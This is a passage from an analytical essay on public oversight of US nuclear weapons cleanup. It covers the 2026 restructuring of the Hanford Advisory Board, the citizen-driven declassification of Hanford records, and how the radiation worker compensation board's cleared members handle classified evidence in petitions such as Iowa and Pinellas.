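The argument from consistency is accurate but limited. Barber (2026) compared the boards in *Following DOE cuts, HAB would be more like other EM panels* and found that the cut would bring Hanford's closer in size to the others. The argument about open places also has some merit, because under the old arrangement a resident who belonged to no organization could compete for only 10 of the 38 seats. Susan Coleman, the board's chair, supported the changes and told King that everyone could still be involved,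 though in a different way from what people were used to.

The legal argument is weaker because the Act requires a fair balance of viewpoints but does not require members to sit as individuals. The Hanford board had operated under the Act for 32 years with seats for organizations.

The department's case on continuity is harder to accept because the department itself had caused much of the disruption. King said the department had approved no new members since October 1, 2024. The Hanford Advisory Board's October membership list (2025) shows vacancies in seats for business, labor, environmental and health groups. In February 2026 about a dozen new and continuing members were still waiting for approval, according to Northwest Public Broadcasting (2026). By May the board was nearly unable to function, Coleman warned in remarks reported in Beaver's *HAB warns membership delays may jeopardize its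 work* (2026). In the fall of 2017, too, the board had not met for months while it waited on the department, according to Northwest News Network's *Hanford Advisory Board Cools Heels Waiting For Energy Department* (2017).

Delays like these can create a reason to replace a board, whether or not anyone intends it. Seats empty as terms run out, the remaining members do more of the work, and the board eventually performs poorly.

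#### The objections

Washington's Department of Ecology called the changes the culmination of years of "decide-announce-defend" decision-making. The board heard about them only when Ray Geimer, the department's site manager, announced them at its August meeting, although Exchange Monitor reported that officials had been discussing them internally for months. In an article for the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business earlier in the year, the board's leaders had thanked Geimer for his openness and transparency. In February the board had sent the three agencies advice titled *Building Trust through Public Involvement* (2026), with an attachment collecting what it had already told them on the subject.

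Nikolas Peterson, who directs the watchdog group Hanford Challenge, said that the department had removed the people who asked hard questions. His group held one of the lost seats, so he is not neutral. Exchange Monitor reported a similar complaint during an earlier dispute over term limits, when board member Gerry Pollet said that the department meant to apply them mostly to public-interest groups. Others argued that members needed about six years to learn the site. Susan Leckband, who helped lead the board for nearly two decades, told King that she did not expect the new board to ask really hard questions, or the department to answer them if it did.

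The tribes object partly because of their status. They are sovereign governments with treaty rights, and the old seats let each nation's representative speak for it. A Yakama member of the new board could offer only a personal opinion. A liaison can presumably still present the tribe's position, but can't vote on the advice.

At-large members can ask hard questions, and some at the other boards have. The Oak Ridge members who raised the treatment of landfill water, for example, were sitting as individuals. But a member who represents an organization has its staff and files to draw on, and a reason to return to the same subject for years. The organization also has its own view of who should represent it. The department could always veto Hanford's members, because it had to approve them, but now it chooses them from the start.

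Outsiders may lose information as well. King said in the interview that reporters often first learned of problems at Hanford from the board's meetings, where officials had to report on progress and take questions. She added that many press requests to the department now go unanswered and that invitations to visit the site have become rare. A board that uses only unclassified material can still make facts public if its members know enough to ask for them, but a smaller board with less experience of the site will probably ask for less.

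#### Since October

In August, Geimer said the department was reviewing 25 potential members, and the state had not decided whether to protest. The changeover date has passed, but the department does not appear to have published the new members' names. It has kept in contact with the boards as a group, announcing in early November that Walsh would join a virtual meeting of their chairs on November 10, according to the Department of Energy's *Learn more about Advisory & Citizen Boards*.

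### The end of the expert board

In 2026 the department decided not to renew the Environmental Management Advisory Board, which had given the head of the cleanup office a different kind of advice. The board was a national panel made up mostly of specialists and people with experience in government or industry. It had 17 members in 2022, and the newest four were an executive at the engineering company Jacobs, a college professor, a retired federal regulator and the mayor of a town next to Hanford, according to Exchange Monitor's *Jacobs Boss, Retired Fed Among Newest Recruits to Cleanup Advisory Board* (2022).

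This panel answered to the department, and some of its members came from companies that could profit from the cleanup, so it should not be seen as the technical adviser the lay boards lacked. Even so, a national panel was better placed than volunteers in one county to compare sites or to ask whether the whole program was spending its money sensibly. The site boards' chairs meet and can make joint recommendations, but they lack the time and background to replace the panel.

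The department could let the panel lapse without anyone else's agreement. Long service and expertise evidently do little to protect a committee when its sponsor no longer wants it.

### Capture and dependence

A board is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the organization it is supposed to question. Capture is hard to prove from outside. The Oak Ridge board's praise for the local cleanup office might be a sign of capture, or the office might be doing good work.

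Dependence is easier to observe than capture, and a board can be dependent without being captured. The Hanford board was still sending critical advice in 2026. According to the Department of Energy, by spring it had issued four pieces of advice since its last report to the other boards, on subjects that included the safety of commuting workers and the future of a contaminated building. The department could change who would give future advice without winning any of these arguments, because it controlled the board's appointments, budget and charter. When it ended the memorandum, it also controlled who heard the board's advice.

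More money for technical advice would not solve this problem if it came from the same office on the same terms. The Rocky Flats panel did well with the department's money, but the department had agreed to let someone else direct that work, and the results were public before it could decide whether it approved of them.

Whether advice lasts also depends on the kind of document it is written into. The Rocky Flats site board closed years ago, but the soil limit outlasted it because the agencies had written it into a cleanup agreement that the department could not change alone. The Hanford board's link to the regulators depended on a memorandum that the department could revoke by letter.

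## How citizens pressed for the release of Hanford's secret records

Members of a site board can use only public information, so one way to help them is to declassify and release more records, which anyone can then read without a security clearance. People around Hanford, which made nearly two-thirds of the plutonium for American weapons, began pressing for such releases about a decade before the site had an advisory board.

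### The 1986 release

In October 1983 the government restarted PUREX, a Hanford plant that extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel. Karen Dorn Steele, a reporter in Spokane, looked into the plant's problems and met farmers across the Columbia River, some of whom had mapped the cancers and early heart attacks among their neighbors. Hanford's top radiological safety officer told her that the department had done no studies beyond the site and would not expect to see anything. As she recalls in The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford's nuclear mission*, her newspaper used the Freedom of Information Act to demand Hanford's old monitoring reports, many still classified after 40 years. Other newspapers and the Hanford Education Action League, a Spokane citizens' group, joined the search.

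On February 27, 1986, the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages of records. In the Arms Control Association's *The Destructive Legacy of Plutonium Reprocessing*, James Thomas, a citizen activist on Hanford since 1984, said the records showed that routine plutonium production, not accidents, had released hundreds of thousands of curies of radioactive iodine into the air. A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released an estimated 15 to 24 curies of radioactive iodine.

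The plants that processed the fuel had no stack filters at first. Wind carried the iodine onto pastures, cows and goats concentrated it in their milk, and the young children who drank the milk got the largest doses to the thyroid. Managers knew about the iodine in the milk within the first year of operations and decided not to tell the public. The reactors also pumped water from the Columbia through their cores and back into the river. Engineers had planned to hold the water for four to six hours so that some of the radioactivity would decay, but as production rose in the late 1950s the holding time fell to as little as 15 minutes.

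The documents also led Dorn Steele to a secret experiment, the Green Run. In December 1949 the Air Force had Hanford process "green" fuel, which had not cooled for the usual time, with the filters off. American officials believed the Soviet Union was making plutonium this way and wanted to practice detecting it. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, put the total release at almost 28,000 curies. The National Park Service gives about 8,000 curies for the iodine alone, and reports that Hanford staff found 600 times the tolerable level on vegetation in nearby Kennewick. According to GAO, the test was not unsafe by the standards of the time, but it exceeded local limits for contamination of plants and animals.

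The government had an ordinary intelligence reason to hide how it detected Soviet plutonium production and a much weaker reason to hide how much iodine fell on Kennewick, but a file on the Green Run could easily contain both kinds of information. After the story appeared, members of Congress from the region received a classified briefing. Tom Foley, who represented Spokane, told Dorn Steele that he had insisted at the briefing that more information about the experiment be released.

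Releasing records lets anyone use them, whereas a classified briefing informs only those who attend. Dorn Steele's newspaper added up the figures for 1944 to 1957 and got nearly 1 million curies of iodine. A later estimate was about 740,000 curies. Archives West's *Roy Haber Hanford Nuclear Reservation Downwinders Case Collection, 1942-1997* describes that estimate as the product of negotiation, extrapolation and historical interpretation. The newspaper's total was about a third higher than the later estimate, but of the right order of magnitude.

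The released records did not settle whether Hanford had made people ill, but they gave residents enough information to insist on an investigation. Residents' concerns about their health led to two federal studies. One found that as many as two million people might have received potentially harmful doses. The other examined more than 3,000 people exposed as young children and found no more thyroid cancer than expected, though critics said it had not properly allowed for uncertainty in the doses.

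The release of the Hanford documents did not guarantee prompt disclosure of later findings. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (1988) examined why the Department of Energy had not released information about radioactive iodine beneath the site before August 1987, about 18 months after the documents came out.

### Millions of pages to review

In December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, announced an Openness Initiative to end unnecessary Cold War secrecy. But although much of Hanford's environmental, safety and health information was unclassified in principle, it was in documents that also contained secrets, so reviewers had to check each one. For example, a report on emissions might also record how much fuel a plant had processed, which could help a reader estimate its plutonium output.

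The department estimated that there were 3.4 to 4.1 million classified pages about Hanford, according to a 1994 working group quoted in the University of Washington's announcement of public workshops on the problem. The 1986 release equaled about half of 1% of that. The group warned that declassifying the rest by existing procedures could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take thousands of person-years.

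That estimate of the labor may have been too high. The National Research Council's figures for the whole department work out to about 31,000 pages per reviewer per year. At that rate, Hanford's pages would take 110 to 130 person-years. The working group may have counted other work, such as finding and redacting the documents, and the Council's figure rested on a department page count that the Council considered very uncertain. But a difference of more than tenfold matters when cost is a main reason for delay and outsiders can't check it.

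The right documents were also hard to find. Meserve and colleagues reported that the department often did not know what records it had or where they were. The National Research Council found that officials were creating classified documents faster than they released old ones. It recommended creating a public index with unclassified titles and separating secret passages from the rest of a document so that later reviewers would have less to do.

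Lay people could influence which records reviewers read first without seeing the records themselves. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Stakeholder Input* (1997) describes 768 comments on the department's classification policy from citizens, scientists and other agencies. About 31% concerned access to information. Partly in response to public requests, the department gave priority to records on human experiments, nuclear tests, and environment, safety and health. Commenters generally agreed that weapon designs should stay secret, which weakens the fear that the public would mainly push for the release of dangerous information. They objected to who made the decisions. Department insiders dominated the review team, and one commenter wrote that "the fox is guarding the chickens".

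### The Hanford Openness Workshops

The workshops the university announced began in October 1997 in Richland, the town beside Hanford. Participants included citizens, regional public interest groups, tribes, Oregon's energy office, Washington's Department of Ecology and the U.S. Department of Energy's Richland office. The Consortium for Risk Evaluation with Stakeholder Participation (CRESP), a university research group funded by the Department of Energy, hosted and facilitated the meetings. CRESP (1998) called them the first such forum at any of the department's sites.

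Participants worked on the system for releasing documents, not on the documents themselves, so they did not need clearances. Their mission was to remove obstacles to information while protecting national security and privacy. They discussed which subjects to declassify first, how people could find records, and how the department could hold managers and contractors to its promises. In April 1999, small groups of participants met with the site's program managers to discuss declassification, information tools, public involvement and openness toward employees. They agreed on specific results to reach by the end of that year's workshops, according to CRESP's spring 1999 newsletter.

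This was a sensible division of work. Its obvious weakness was that a citizen who can ask for emissions records before production records still can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contained a weapons secret or just something embarrassing.

In August 1998, after four one-day workshops, the participants issued 51 recommendations. They wanted the department to make openness part of contracts and performance reviews, and suggested tying 5% to 6% of contractors' fees to it. They also wanted the department to protect employees who raised concerns, make documents easier to find, use electronic tools to speed up declassification, and hold more workshops, including one on tribal concerns. The whole effort involved about $10,000 in indirect costs and a good deal of donated work, according to the Hanford Advisory Board's *Revised Meeting Summary* (1998).

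The board discussed the recommendations that December. One member thought the proposals on fees were micromanagement. Jim Watts asked whether a return to military production could reverse the gains. Mary Lou Blazek of Oregon's energy office, the workshops' spokesperson, answered that production would mean more classified documents. Norm Buske, an alternate for the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, called the process a sham that would perpetuate the culture of secrecy, and he abstained. In *HAB Consensus Advice #89* (1998), the rest of the Hanford Advisory Board urged the department to embrace the concepts behind the recommendations.

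### What the department carried out

The clearest result was a second series of workshops. The department approved five for 1999, including one on tribal concerns, and the series produced its own report. Other successes are harder to credit to the participants. Blazek told the board that the department had added more than 270,000 pages to OpenNet, its online database of declassified documents, in fiscal year 1998. Even if every page had come from Hanford's classified files, that would be only about 7% or 8% of those files, and the department was already declassifying documents before the workshops began. In December 1997, eight months before the recommendations appeared, it had also proposed stronger protection for contractor employees who reported safety concerns, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Openness Press Conference Fact Sheets* (1997).

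The department resisted the proposals that would have cost contractors money. In September 1999, headquarters answered that openness was already an important factor in contractors' fees, and that the official who set the fees would use his or her judgment. In a January 2000 letter attached to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Meeting Minutes* (2000), the participants replied that without a specific measure, a contractor could ignore openness and still collect most or all of its fee. They also repeated their request for a standard clause letting the department withhold 6% of a fee if a contractor did not provide information in time.

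The department's letters to the board are vague about the rest. In *Response to HAB Consensus Advice #89*, Randolph (1999) reported "substantial progress" on "a number of" the recommendations, which could mean most of them or only a few.

By February 2000 the board was praising the progress but had adopted the workshops' conclusion that openness was "not truly institutionalized". The Hanford Advisory Board's *HAB Consensus Advice #104* (2000) asked for periodic reviews and for an account of progress by the board's June meeting. In *Response to HAB Advice #104*, Marvin (2000) replied in May that program managers had "considered" all of the latest recommendations. She assumed that one document, the department's February response to the workshops' report, counted as the review, although the board had asked for periodic ones.

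### Who should have to make the case

The National Research Council had proposed a more basic change in 1995, which would put the burden of proof on officials who wanted to keep information secret rather than on people who wanted it released. The officials would have to identify how release could damage national security, or show that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

This would address a weakness the workshops left in place. Reviewers have more to fear from releasing too much than from withholding too much. The Hanford participants tried to correct this with money and performance reviews, which the Council also favored. The Council's proposal would also require reviewers to give a reason for secrecy that others could examine.

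Putting the burden of proof on the department seems to me to be worth much less than it sounds if the department also decides whether it has met that burden. One commenter on the department's policy wanted officials to make their case to "an outside and impartial entity". The Council suggested an advisory board of outside experts, but the Secretary would appoint its members and the board could only make recommendations. Iraq's use of an old American enrichment design showed that there is also reason for caution about releasing information.

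The U.S. Department of Energy adopted part of the program. In January 1998 it issued its classification policy as a formal regulation, which is listed on its *Openness Policy* page. The Council had recommended a regulation because rulemaking allows public comment and court review. But the department kept its central presumption that new Restricted Data is classified from the start, and its officials still decide what to release.

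### Whether the gains lasted

The openness drive lost momentum within about five years. In 1998 the board heard that declassification funding was tight. Reviewers then found nuclear weapons information in records that other agencies had sent to the National Archives for automatic declassification, and Congress required the department to help screen such files again. Allegations that China had spied on the weapons laboratories followed. At a Harvard meeting in November 1999, recorded in the Belfer Center's *Secrecy Versus Openness*, the department's head of classification said the new reviews had dramatically slowed declassification. Albert Narath, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, noted that the department's openness panel had not met publicly since a session at Hanford in February 1998.

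The reversal was partly justified, because the mistakes in the files were real, and Narath conceded that the balance might have shifted slightly too far toward openness. But many at the meeting thought that rechecking thousands of old documents was a poor use of security money. Reviewers who might have been releasing new material to citizens were going back over old material instead.

The records people had already obtained proved much more durable. Oregon State University keeps copies of the monitoring reports open to researchers, according to its *Hanford Site Forty-Year Environmental Data Collection, 1943-1986*, and the Department of Energy has digitized reports in its online reading room. The Hanford Field Office's *Electronic FOIA Reading Room* still directs visitors to a public collection of Hanford documents. Officials can stop releasing records, but it would be very hard to recall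 those that newspapers, libraries and courts have used for decades.

The 2026 changes to the Hanford board suggest that access to current information is less secure. The Oregon Department of Energy complained in its *Oregon Hanford Fiscal Year 2028 Cleanup Priorities Comments* that the Hanford office had not always released communications promptly in recent years. It recommended more staff and support for the office's communications team, which would not require declassifying anything.

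## A radiation compensation board whose worker members can hold clearances

The release of Hanford's old records opened them to the public, but reviewers still withheld some passages. A security clearance can give a few outsiders access to such restricted material. The Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health advises the US health department on compensation for nuclear weapons workers with cancer. Its members include retired plant operators and union members, and federal law lets every member apply for a clearance.

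### How the program decides whom to pay

Congress created the compensation program in 2000. A weapons worker whose cancer probably came from radiation on the job can receive $150,000 and medical benefits. The cause is hard to prove because a tumor from radiation looks like any other.

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency within the health department, therefore carries out *dose reconstruction*, which means estimating how much radiation a worker received. It starts with the worker's own monitoring records, such as badge readings and urine tests. Where those are incomplete, it uses coworkers' results and a technical account of the plant called a site profile. The program then calculates the probability that radiation caused the cancer:

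probability of causation = risk from radiation ÷ (risk from radiation + risk from everything else)

If radiation doubled someone's ordinary risk of a cancer, the probability that radiation caused the cancer is 50%, which is the threshold for payment. The program uses an estimate of this probability near the top of the plausible range, so uncertainty tends to favor the worker.

Congress created the *Special Exposure Cohort* for workers whose records are too poor to estimate their radiation doses. People in the cohort who worked for at least 250 days in a covered job and have one of 22 specified cancers can receive payment without a dose reconstruction. Workers or their survivors can petition to add a class of employees. NIOSH evaluates the petition, the board makes a recommendation and the health secretary decides. According to NIOSH's *Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health*, the board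 considers whether estimating the class's doses is infeasible and whether there is a reasonable likelihood that the radiation endangered the workers' health.

Petitioners can win by showing that nobody can know the dose workers received. They therefore look for gaps in the records, but at a weapons plant it can be hard for an outsider to tell whether a record is missing or classified.

The President appoints the board's members, and the law requires a balance of scientific, medical and worker perspectives. *Meeting #163* (2026), a transcript from the Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health, lists a dozen members present in February. Josie Beach worked at Hanford for decades as a nuclear chemical operator. Brad Clawson handled spent reactor fuel in Idaho and held several offices in his union local. They serve with physicians and radiation scientists, including Paul Ziemer, who was an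 assistant secretary of energy in the early 1990s. Beach and Clawson know far more about nuclear plants than most residents on a site board, but they count as lay members because they hold their seats as workers.

The board also has a technical contractor, SC&A, which checks NIOSH's work. The site boards have to ask the Department of Energy to pay for that kind of help.

### What the law lets members see

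The board's rights come from a statute, the U.S. Code's *Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health*. Under it, the Secretary of Energy "shall" give members, staff and contractors an opportunity to apply for a clearance "for any matter for which such a clearance is appropriate". The secretary "should", a weaker term, decide within 180 days of receiving a completed application. Congress also required the department to report each year how many applications it had received, granted and denied.

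A separate clause requires the secretary to give the board and its contractors access, "in accordance with law", to any information that the board considers relevant to its work, including Restricted Data and records that the Privacy Act protects.

The board is in a much stronger position than a site board because Congress defined its task and let it judge what is relevant to that task. The Department of Energy holds most of the secrets, but it doesn't help decide claims or receive the board's advice, so it has less opportunity to punish members who ask for awkward documents.

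The law guarantees only an opportunity to apply for a clearance, and an applicant may still fail the background check. Members can also serve without a clearance, so a board may have some voting members who have read the restricted evidence and others who must rely on their colleagues' account of it.

### From application to published report

The Department of Energy's *Security Plan for the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program* (2009) set out how access would work. Its rules for NIOSH also applied to board members.

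The plan warns that an adversary could learn a great deal about American weapons "merely by reading reports" from the compensation program. This is plausible, because an analyst estimating the dose of someone who assembled warheads may want to know what the radioactive parts contained, how large they were and how long the worker stood beside them, all of which would also interest a weapons designer. The department responded by controlling who could read the records and what those readers could write afterward.

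Most of the records were Secret Restricted Data, so board members needed a Q clearance and could see nothing classified until it was granted. To apply, NIOSH had to send the department a letter with three forms attached, and could not send it by email. The applicant then filled out an online questionnaire and had to start again if the deadline passed. According to the plan, getting the clearance could easily take up to a year, about twice the target in the statute. Investigators repeated the check every five years. Members who left the board normally lost their clearance.

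A year's wait for a clearance is long in a program for people with cancer. It also gives the board a reason to keep experienced members, because new members may attend several meetings before they can read the records under discussion.

A Q clearance did not give members access to all the files. The department divided weapons information into categories called Sigmas, and members might need separate permission for these, sometimes just to enter a site. The department's weapons agency granted this permission for one year at a time, but some petitions take much longer.

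**Interviewing workers.** Former workers can fill gaps in the records, but many must still protect classified information. If an interview at an active site was likely to touch on classified subjects, a cleared interviewer had to hold it in a secure room, and nobody could record it. An uncleared interviewer had to tell the worker beforehand that classified subjects were off limits. If the worker could not avoid them, the interview had to move to a secure place with a cleared interviewer. For closed sites, an official could accept the risk of meeting elsewhere if a worker was too old or ill to travel.

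Under these rules, the worker may have to decide on the spot whether a detail from 1962 is still secret. A cautious person will probably leave it out, and the interviewer may never know it existed.

At an active site, classification officers had to check an interviewer's notes before they left the premises. For a closed site, the team sent its notes to headquarters by courier, double-wrapped, with numbered pages and, where possible, full sentences so that the reviewer could follow them. Draft reports then went through review, and were reviewed again if the authors changed technical details such as the quantity or physical form of a material. The final report needed another check before publication. Anyone who ignored a reviewer's decision could face a security inquiry, but people who relied on a decision were safe if the department later reversed it.

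When reviewers found something secret, the department promised to suggest replacement wording that made the same point without revealing it. Such wording is more useful to a reader than a blacked-out line, but it can conceal that something was removed. If a draft gave the weight of uranium that workers handled each day, and the published report said only that they handled it "routinely", the conclusion might stay the same without the number that let others test it. An ordinary reader would not know that anything had changed. A cleared member who has seen both versions can object, and this may be the most useful thing such a member can do, since he or she cannot publish the original.

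### The Iowa Army Ammunition Plant

The board had to deal with secret evidence early on, in a petition concerning a plant near Burlington, Iowa, where workers assembled nuclear weapons in an area called Line 1. The petition sought cohort status for nearly everyone who worked there between 1947 and 1974, from engineers to guards.

*Dose reconstruction for occupational ionizing radiation exposure among atomic weapons workers* (Fuortes, Mikulski and Field, 2005) reported that NIOSH had received 605 of the plant's cases for dose reconstruction, 379 of which involved at least one cancer linked to radiation. It described monitoring and protection in the early years as "rudimentary and sporadic". Field later served on the board for 13 years.

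NIOSH had approved a site profile for the plant in April 2004 and was revising it when the board discussed the petition on February 9, 2005. The revised version had not cleared classification review. The workers therefore could not read NIOSH's latest account of how it would estimate their doses while the board considered whether NIOSH could do so.

Secrecy is not one of the board's criteria for adding a class. A member who objects to secret evidence has to argue on grounds of feasibility that NIOSH can't make a sufficiently accurate estimate from evidence it can use openly. In Iowa, both the limited early monitoring and the secrecy seem to have mattered.

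NIOSH responded by finishing the 79-page revision, which it issued on March 14. According to NIOSH's *Iowa Ordnance Plant*, the new version took account of public comments and extended dose reconstruction to early workers whom the plant had not monitored. NIOSH also added a five-page supplement to its evaluation of the petition. The workers now had a published method to examine, but it came so soon after the February meeting that they had little time to do so.

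On April 25, Iowa's governor urged the board to support the workers, according to Vote Smart's *Governor Vilsack Backs Nuclear Weapons Workers in Their Requests for Illness Compensation* (2005). The board discussed the petition again the next day. It recommended adding people who had worked on Line 1 from March 1949 through 1974, and the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, added them. The class took effect on June 19, according to NIOSH's chronology of the case. A smaller class followed in September, covering radiographers who had worked at the plant in 1948 and early 1949. NIOSH excluded the period before May 1948 because Line 1 had no radioactive material then.

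The Iowa case shows that publishing an unclassified method late may not be enough to make a dose estimate acceptable. It is a limited precedent against secret evidence, because the secretary had to make a finding about feasibility, and the poor early records might have been enough for that on their own. The board also made its recommendation before the technical review was finished, since SC&A's final draft on the site profile is dated June 2005.

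Fuortes and colleagues found that 87% of the reported cancers were among the 22 that qualify for cohort payment. People with other cancers still needed a dose reconstruction, even though the government had just found that it could not estimate important doses at the plant. In December NIOSH cut the site profile to 19 pages to reflect the secretary's finding.

#### NIOSH's earlier position and its later rules

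NIOSH itself had once refused to use classified evidence. It wanted to find out why more than 65 workers at the K-25 uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge had developed multiple myeloma, a usually fatal blood cancer, but some of the information about chemicals and radiation at the plant was classified. In a letter about the plant, NIOSH (1995) explained that its policy was to keep classified information out of its studies of workers' health, because open research protected scientific integrity and public credibility.

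The letter asked the department to declassify all data on workers' exposures. Failing that, it proposed a code to hide the identity of secret compounds. Researchers could then test whether people exposed to "substance A" had more cancer without learning what substance A was. The code cleverly separates the health question from the weapons secret, but a worker at another plant could read the finding and still not know which substance to avoid.

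Larry Elliott, who signed the letter, was the board's federal officer from 2002 to 2005, so the people running the Iowa case knew about the objection to secret evidence. The board returned to the use of classified data in January 2006.

NIOSH now takes a less strict position. Its *Handling Sensitive Data* says that NIOSH relies on unclassified information as much as possible. It uses classified records when no unclassified source can supply missing information, or when the unclassified sources are incomplete, implausible or plainly wrong. A separate policy covers how the board handles classified information and how NIOSH uses it to evaluate petitions.

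### Can a public decision rest on secret reasons?

The Iowa case raises a general objection to using secret evidence against people who cannot see it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A government that refuses someone compensation owes that person a reason.
2. A reason justifies a decision to someone only if that person can examine it and answer it.
3. People without clearances cannot examine classified evidence.
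4. So the government should not refuse compensation for reasons that depend on classified evidence.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is partly about respect, because telling a sick person "we have checked and you don't qualify" asks them to obey. It is also about accuracy. A man who worked on Line 1 may know that a ventilation fan was always broken, but he can't correct NIOSH's assumption that it worked if he isn't allowed to read it.

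Clearing board members lets them examine the evidence for everyone else, which gives claimants real protection against a careless or dishonest reading. But a member who handled fuel in Idaho doesn't know about the fan in Iowa. To find out, he would have to ask the Iowa workers, and the question might reveal the secret. Representation therefore protects claimants better from bad faith than from honest mistakes about their workplace.

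The political theorist Dennis Thompson offers a different reply in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). He argues that democracy needs publicity so that citizens can hold officials to account, but that some policies citizens may reasonably want would fail if officials carried them out in public. In his view, secrecy can be legitimate if citizens and their representatives can openly debate whether to allow it. They should know that this kind of file exists and who may keep it closed, even if they don't know what is in it. He also considers limiting secrecy by keeping only part of a policy secret or by disclosing it later.

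The compensation program does fairly well by this standard. Congress established the board's access rights in public, and the department's security plan and NIOSH's policy are public documents. But Thompson's test fits a general policy better than a single claim. A worker can agree that bomb designs should stay secret and still have no way of knowing whether NIOSH estimated their dose correctly. Later disclosure also does little for a worker who may die before it happens.

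The argument against secret evidence goes too far if it rules out such evidence altogether. A classified file might show that workers handled far more plutonium than the public record suggests, and refusing to read it would hurt the people the ban is meant to protect. The better rule would let NIOSH use secret evidence in a worker's favor but bar it from denying a claim unless it can support the denial with evidence that the worker can see.

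Under that rule, some people would receive money for cancers that had nothing to do with their work. But the program already accepts this when it uses high estimates of causation and when it pays everyone in a cohort with a listed cancer. The program also has a practical way around the secrecy, since NIOSH can often publish an upper limit on the dose without the classified information behind it. Claimants can then at least argue about whether the limit is high enough, though they will still have trouble if the only good argument for the limit is classified.

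### The Pinellas Plant petition

A Florida case has raised these questions again. The Pinellas Plant made parts for nuclear weapons. From 1975 it also assembled small generators that turn the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity. The petition in the case covers people who worked there between August 1957 and December 1990. In December 2021 NIOSH told the board that it could reconstruct their radiation doses.

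The petitioners had about twenty minutes to reply, according to Cold War Patriots, a group that supports former nuclear workers. One petitioner said her request for Department of Energy records went unacknowledged for a couple of years, until the department asked whether she still wanted them.

By 2026 the dispute was about whether workers at the Pinellas Plant could have inhaled or swallowed loose plutonium. NIOSH and SC&A believe the plutonium arrived sealed inside three layers of metal. Denise DeGarmo, who represents the petitioners, argues that the plant also handled it in other forms. The petitioners had submitted more than 400 documents, according to the Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health's *Pinellas Plant Work Group Meeting Minutes* (2026).

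#### What a worker member noticed

Clawson, who chairs the board's Pinellas work group, opened its January 29 meeting by saying that he was dissatisfied with NIOSH's and SC&A's investigations and favored cohort status. He said he had gone through the plant's contracts and was amazed at how many classified operations they pointed to (Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health, 2026). He had recognized code words in them from his past at Pantex and the Nevada Test Site.

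A site board would probably not have done this, because a resident could have read the same contracts without recognizing a code word. The chairman had already taken a side, but Ziemer usefully pointed out that plants did not always carry out the contracts they signed, so a contract to ship something does not prove that it arrived.

At the meeting, Beach praised DeGarmo's presentation and then asked for a reference to support each point, because she was not a researcher and found the material hard to search. Access to more documents does little to help members who can't find the information they need in them.

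EECAP's *Pinellas Plant ABRWH Transcript Digest* (2026) reports that Clawson told the group several members still had Q clearances and could read classified files, sometimes by traveling to a secure site. EECAP also hosts the petitioners' case, so its summary is partisan, but the official minutes record a brief discussion of materials available at the department's offices in Germantown, Maryland. The meeting ended without a recommendation.

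#### The contractor's answer

The full board met in Tampa in August. DeGarmo presented the petitioners' case there, including the paper *Evaluating the Reliability of Occupational Dose Reconstruction at the Pinellas Plant* (DeGarmo 2026). Barton (2026) answered for SC&A in *SC&A Response to Pinellas Plant Issues*, going through the petitioners' claims one at a time and concluding that NIOSH could reconstruct the doses.

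Some of the answers are very strong. DeGarmo had cited a water sample with 2.9 microcuries of plutonium per milliliter, but the correct figure was 100 billion times smaller. The petitioners had also asked about 91 kilograms of plutonium-238 that seemed to have gone to Pinellas but did not appear in the plant's records. According to Barton, the 91 kilograms was the supplier's total for all its customers over two years.

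Other answers are less complete. Barton compared plutonium in environmental samples with the plutonium in the generators. The ratio of plutonium-238 to plutonium-239 is about 0.036 in fallout from weapons tests and 4 or 5 in generator fuel, and the ratio in the samples resembled that of fallout. This is good evidence that the generators did not leak, but weaker evidence against a release of nearly pure plutonium-239, which the petitioners also suspected. On that question, SC&A relied more on other evidence, including about 100 samples from workers, air and the surroundings that showed no sign of an intake from the plant.

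Classification mattered most for a project called Heather, which developed a glass component for a nuclear weapon. None of NIOSH's documents on Pinellas mentioned it. DeGarmo argued that workers had mixed uranium powder into the glass at the plant, and showed a photograph that she said came from one of the glassblowers. Barton answered that site records showed the glass already contained uranium when it arrived, and that even the worst-case doses were well below the department's limits.

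SC&A may well be right about Heather. The water sample dispute involved a misplaced decimal point, which anyone can check. But to settle what happened to the glass, someone has to weigh a worker's photograph against records of a classified project, and the petitioners can't be sure they have seen all of those records. A cleared member who read the full file could tell them whether it supported Barton's account, though perhaps not why.

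#### Who has to prove what

Two weeks after the January meeting, another of the board's groups argued about missing records in general. Brant Ulsh, a NIOSH scientist, told the Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health's *Special Exposure Cohort (SEC) Issues (Including the 250-Day Issue) Work Group Meeting* (2026) that NIOSH presumes a set of exposure data is complete and then looks for evidence that it isn't. SC&A wanted to start with no presumption either way.

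Ulsh argued that nobody can prove a negative. However hard NIOSH looks, someone can still suggest there is an undiscovered file cabinet or a "hypothetical black operation" with unmonitored workers. If such suggestions needed no evidence, every petition would succeed.

He is right that speculation should not be enough. But failing to find missing records is good evidence that none are missing only if the search would have found them. Suppose NIOSH compares its database with the plant's logbooks and they match. The match is reassuring if the logbooks covered every building, but much less so if the secret building had separate logbooks in a vault that nobody opened. Petitioners without clearances can't open the vault, so it is unfair to expect them to produce the records inside.

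Clearances have a value here that tends to be left out of the argument about secret reasons. A cleared member can read the restricted files and test a suspicion that otherwise nobody could. The statute gives the board the right to do this at Pinellas. Whether it helps depends on whether members use that right and are allowed to tell the petitioners at least which files they read.

#### Leaks

Clawson's conduct in January suggests that an experienced worker may be a fairly safe choice for a clearance, despite the usual objection that lay members might give secrets away. He told the meeting that he would not discuss a few code words at all because he knew their importance.

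Telling a public meeting that some words were too important to discuss carried a small risk, since it hinted to listeners where to look. Even careful members can reveal a little through what they decline to say, and the department's review of notes and drafts cannot catch a remark made in a live meeting.

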